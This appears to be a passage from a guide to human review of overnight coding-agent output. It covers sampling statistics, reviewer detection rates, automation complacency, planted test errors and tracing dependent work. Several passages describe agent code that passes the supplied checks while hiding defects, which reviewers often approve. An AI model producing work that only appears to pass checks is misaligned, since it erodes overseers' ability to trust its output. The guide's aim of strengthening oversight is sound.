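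Coding agents may run into conflicts more often. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents and found textual conflicts in 27.67%. Their sample contained only unmerged pull requests, which probably raises the figure, and work left for one night has less time to develop conflicts than work left open indefinitely. The conflict rate rose from about 10% for changes of around 2 lines to nearly 30% for changes of around 25, which is another reason to keep tasks small.

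Git reports a conflict only when two changes overlap in the text. If a colleague renames a function while the agent adds a call to the old name in another file, Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program breaks. So the gates have to run again on the merged version.

### What to read and what to sample

The reviewer next reads the recorded stops, since one answer may unblock several tasks. The reviewer then reads the assumptions, starting with those that many tasks share. If the person who requested the library upgrade wanted the newest version instead of the smallest change, the reviewer can reject task C without reading the patch.

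For the remaining work, it's tempting to pick a few tasks at random. Suppose 4 of the 40 are wrong and the reviewer checks 10. The chance that the sample contains none of the 4 is

$$\frac{\binom{36}{10}}{\binom{40}{10}}=\frac{30\times29\times28\times27}{40\times39\times38\times37}\approx 30\%$$

If four tasks in a queue of 40 are wrong, a reviewer would have to check 21 randomly chosen tasks, more than half the queue, to get the chance of missing all four below 5%. If only one task is wrong, a random sample of 10 misses it 75% of the time.

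That is acceptable for a misspelt filename but not for deleting the company's only backups. The expected loss used to decide whether an agent should wait can also be used to decide what a person must read. The reviewer should therefore always read deletions, payments, messages to customers and any result that many later tasks used. The operator should write this list before the run and base it on the type of action, because an agent's confidence is a poor guide to which tasks are wrong.

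Reviewers should randomly choose the rest of the tasks to review, because people tend to pick work that looks odd, and a wrong result may look normal. They can also read suspicious tasks, such as a pass after several failures or a run that a text classifier has flagged, but only the randomly chosen tasks can be used to estimate the error rate.

Suppose a reviewer checks n random tasks from a queue of thousands and finds no errors. If the true error rate were r, the chance of this would be about (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 5% and n = 60, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so sixty clean checks put the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean checks.

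Because the sample is random, this calculation is valid for the queue it came from, even if one misread instruction caused all the errors. The result may not apply to the next night, when the work may be different. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no errors in 178 claims by an AI code reviewer, which would give an upper limit of about 2.1% on the error rate. Kwon declined to use that limit because the claims weren't independent and the judging was incomplete.

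### How much reviewers miss

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

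They also rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which the defect remained. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

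If a reviewer notices 39% of errors and 4 of 40 tasks are wrong, the chance of finding nothing in a sample of 10 rises from 30% to about 66%. Sixty clean checks in a large queue then put the error rate below about 12%, not 5%. The study's participants were 25 years old on average and had no stake in the code, so a company's own staff may do better. Detection also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so any single rate is a rough guide.

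Reliable agents can make this problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people wrongly relied on automation more often when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Similarly, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Eleven cases are very few, but a reviewer probably reads the thirtieth good result in a row less closely than the first.

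The volume of work also affects review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the total number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load doubled.

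| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. The extra work was therefore mostly approved without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects nobody has acted on. The evidence also comes from only one company, and an unusually enthusiastic one. Most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026).

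He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, which seems right for an overnight queue too. If a careful check takes 11 minutes, a reviewer with two hours can check ten tasks. If the reviewer approves 40 in that time, at least 30 won't have been checked carefully.

### Making the review harder to skim

Asking reviewers to be sceptical probably won't be enough. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. But this was self-reported, and participants in the Python study accepted most of the hidden defects.

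A better method is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations. For task B, the reviewer could total a few invoices from the original files and write down the result before opening the agent's list. The same summary notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. The agent should therefore point to the invoice and the ledger line instead of writing a persuasive paragraph about them. People found most of Wu's silent failures by looking at what the system produced, so the reviewer should open the finished file as well as its log entry.

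Rejecting a result should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a form, reviewers will approve more bad results.

Reading an AI-written review may not save a human reviewer time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such reviews didn't save expert developers time. The reviews led the developers to find more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and drew their attention to whatever the model had mentioned. It seems safer to form an opinion of the work before reading an AI-written review.

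Reviewers also check more when they expect to answer for the decision, according to a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper proposes that independent auditors select pieces of AI-written work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can explain a piece, work on it stops. The proposal is for AI laboratories and is untested, but a small company could, once a week, ask whoever approved a task to explain it to a colleague.

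### Planting known errors

An operator can estimate what share of errors reviewers find by planting some on purpose. For example, a program might swap two digits in one match from task B, or put the wrong date in a draft from task E. The program records the changes in a list the reviewers can't see. If the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is about 60%.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If they caught 60% of the planted errors and found 6 real ones, the work they read probably contained about 6/0.6 = 10 real errors, so about 4 are still there. Obvious planted errors make reviewers look better than they are and the estimate too low, so copies of mistakes from earlier nights are the best choice. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

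The test also needs to include clean work, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes to scientific code. Automatic gates stopped 18 of the defects, and the other 47 went to a reviewing model. The model chosen for the job, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 46 of them but also rejected 40 of the 69 clean changes. Other models rejected fewer clean changes but missed more defects.

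Small tests can usually reveal only very large differences between review methods. Kwon compared ways of running an AI reviewer on eight cases with planted defects. To show a difference at the usual 5% level, one method would have had to beat another on at least six cases and lose on none. A company that plants two errors a night will need months to learn whether a new checklist helps.

The planted errors must never reach a customer, so the program should add them only to review copies, and the outbox should send the originals. The operator should tell the reviewers that planted errors exist and afterwards show them which ones they missed. In the Python study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice may explain part of that gain.

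### Tracing and undoing dependent work

Suppose the reviewer finds at 07:10 that the agent treated a dollar invoice as euros in task B. Other tasks may have used the result. The log lists the hashes of the files each task read and wrote, so a program can find them:

1. It starts a list with the hash of the bad match file.
2. It finds every task that read a file on the list.
3. It adds the files those tasks wrote.
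4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds no new task.

In this case it might find a monthly report, a summary based on the report and two letters to suppliers. The operator holds the letters in the outbox and undoes the changes starting with the latest, so that no remaining file depends on one that has been removed. The harness then puts task B back in the queue with a corrected instruction, followed by the tasks that used B's output.

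The agent's notes are harder to deal with. If it wrongly wrote "all suppliers invoice in euros" at 00:35 and every later session read the notes, the program will flag the rest of the night's work, even though most of it has nothing to do with currencies. A person can narrow the list by looking for tasks that involve supplier invoices. But they have to correct the note first, or the agent will make the same mistake the next night.

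When a flagged task is an ordinary script, reviewers can save time by rerunning it and tracing no further if the result hasn't changed. A language model may word a letter differently on every run, so a different file hash doesn't show that the error mattered, and somebody has to compare the amounts and dates in the old and new letters.

If the reviewer finds even one error in the sample, they should also read every unread task of the same kind before releasing any of them. The other letters in the outbox can go out once somebody has approved them.

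### Turning each error into a gate

After correcting a mistake, the operator should add a check that would have caught it, which programmers call a regression test. In the astrophysics pipeline, a person reported an indexing error in trusted human-written code, and the coding agent fixed the error and added such a test. For the dollar invoice, the new check could reject any match between two amounts in different currencies unless the file also contains an exchange rate.

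The gate must reject the saved bad result and accept the corrected one. The operator should run it on the bad result first, because a broken check can pass for months without anyone noticing, as Wu discovered. The operator should then run it on results from earlier nights, where it may find the same mistake in work that somebody has already approved. If it rejects a lot of good work, it needs a narrower rule.

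Some errors concern facts that no gate can establish, such as who caused the €180 difference. The remedy is to ask about those facts before the agent starts at 22:00, or to add the action to the list that a person always reads.
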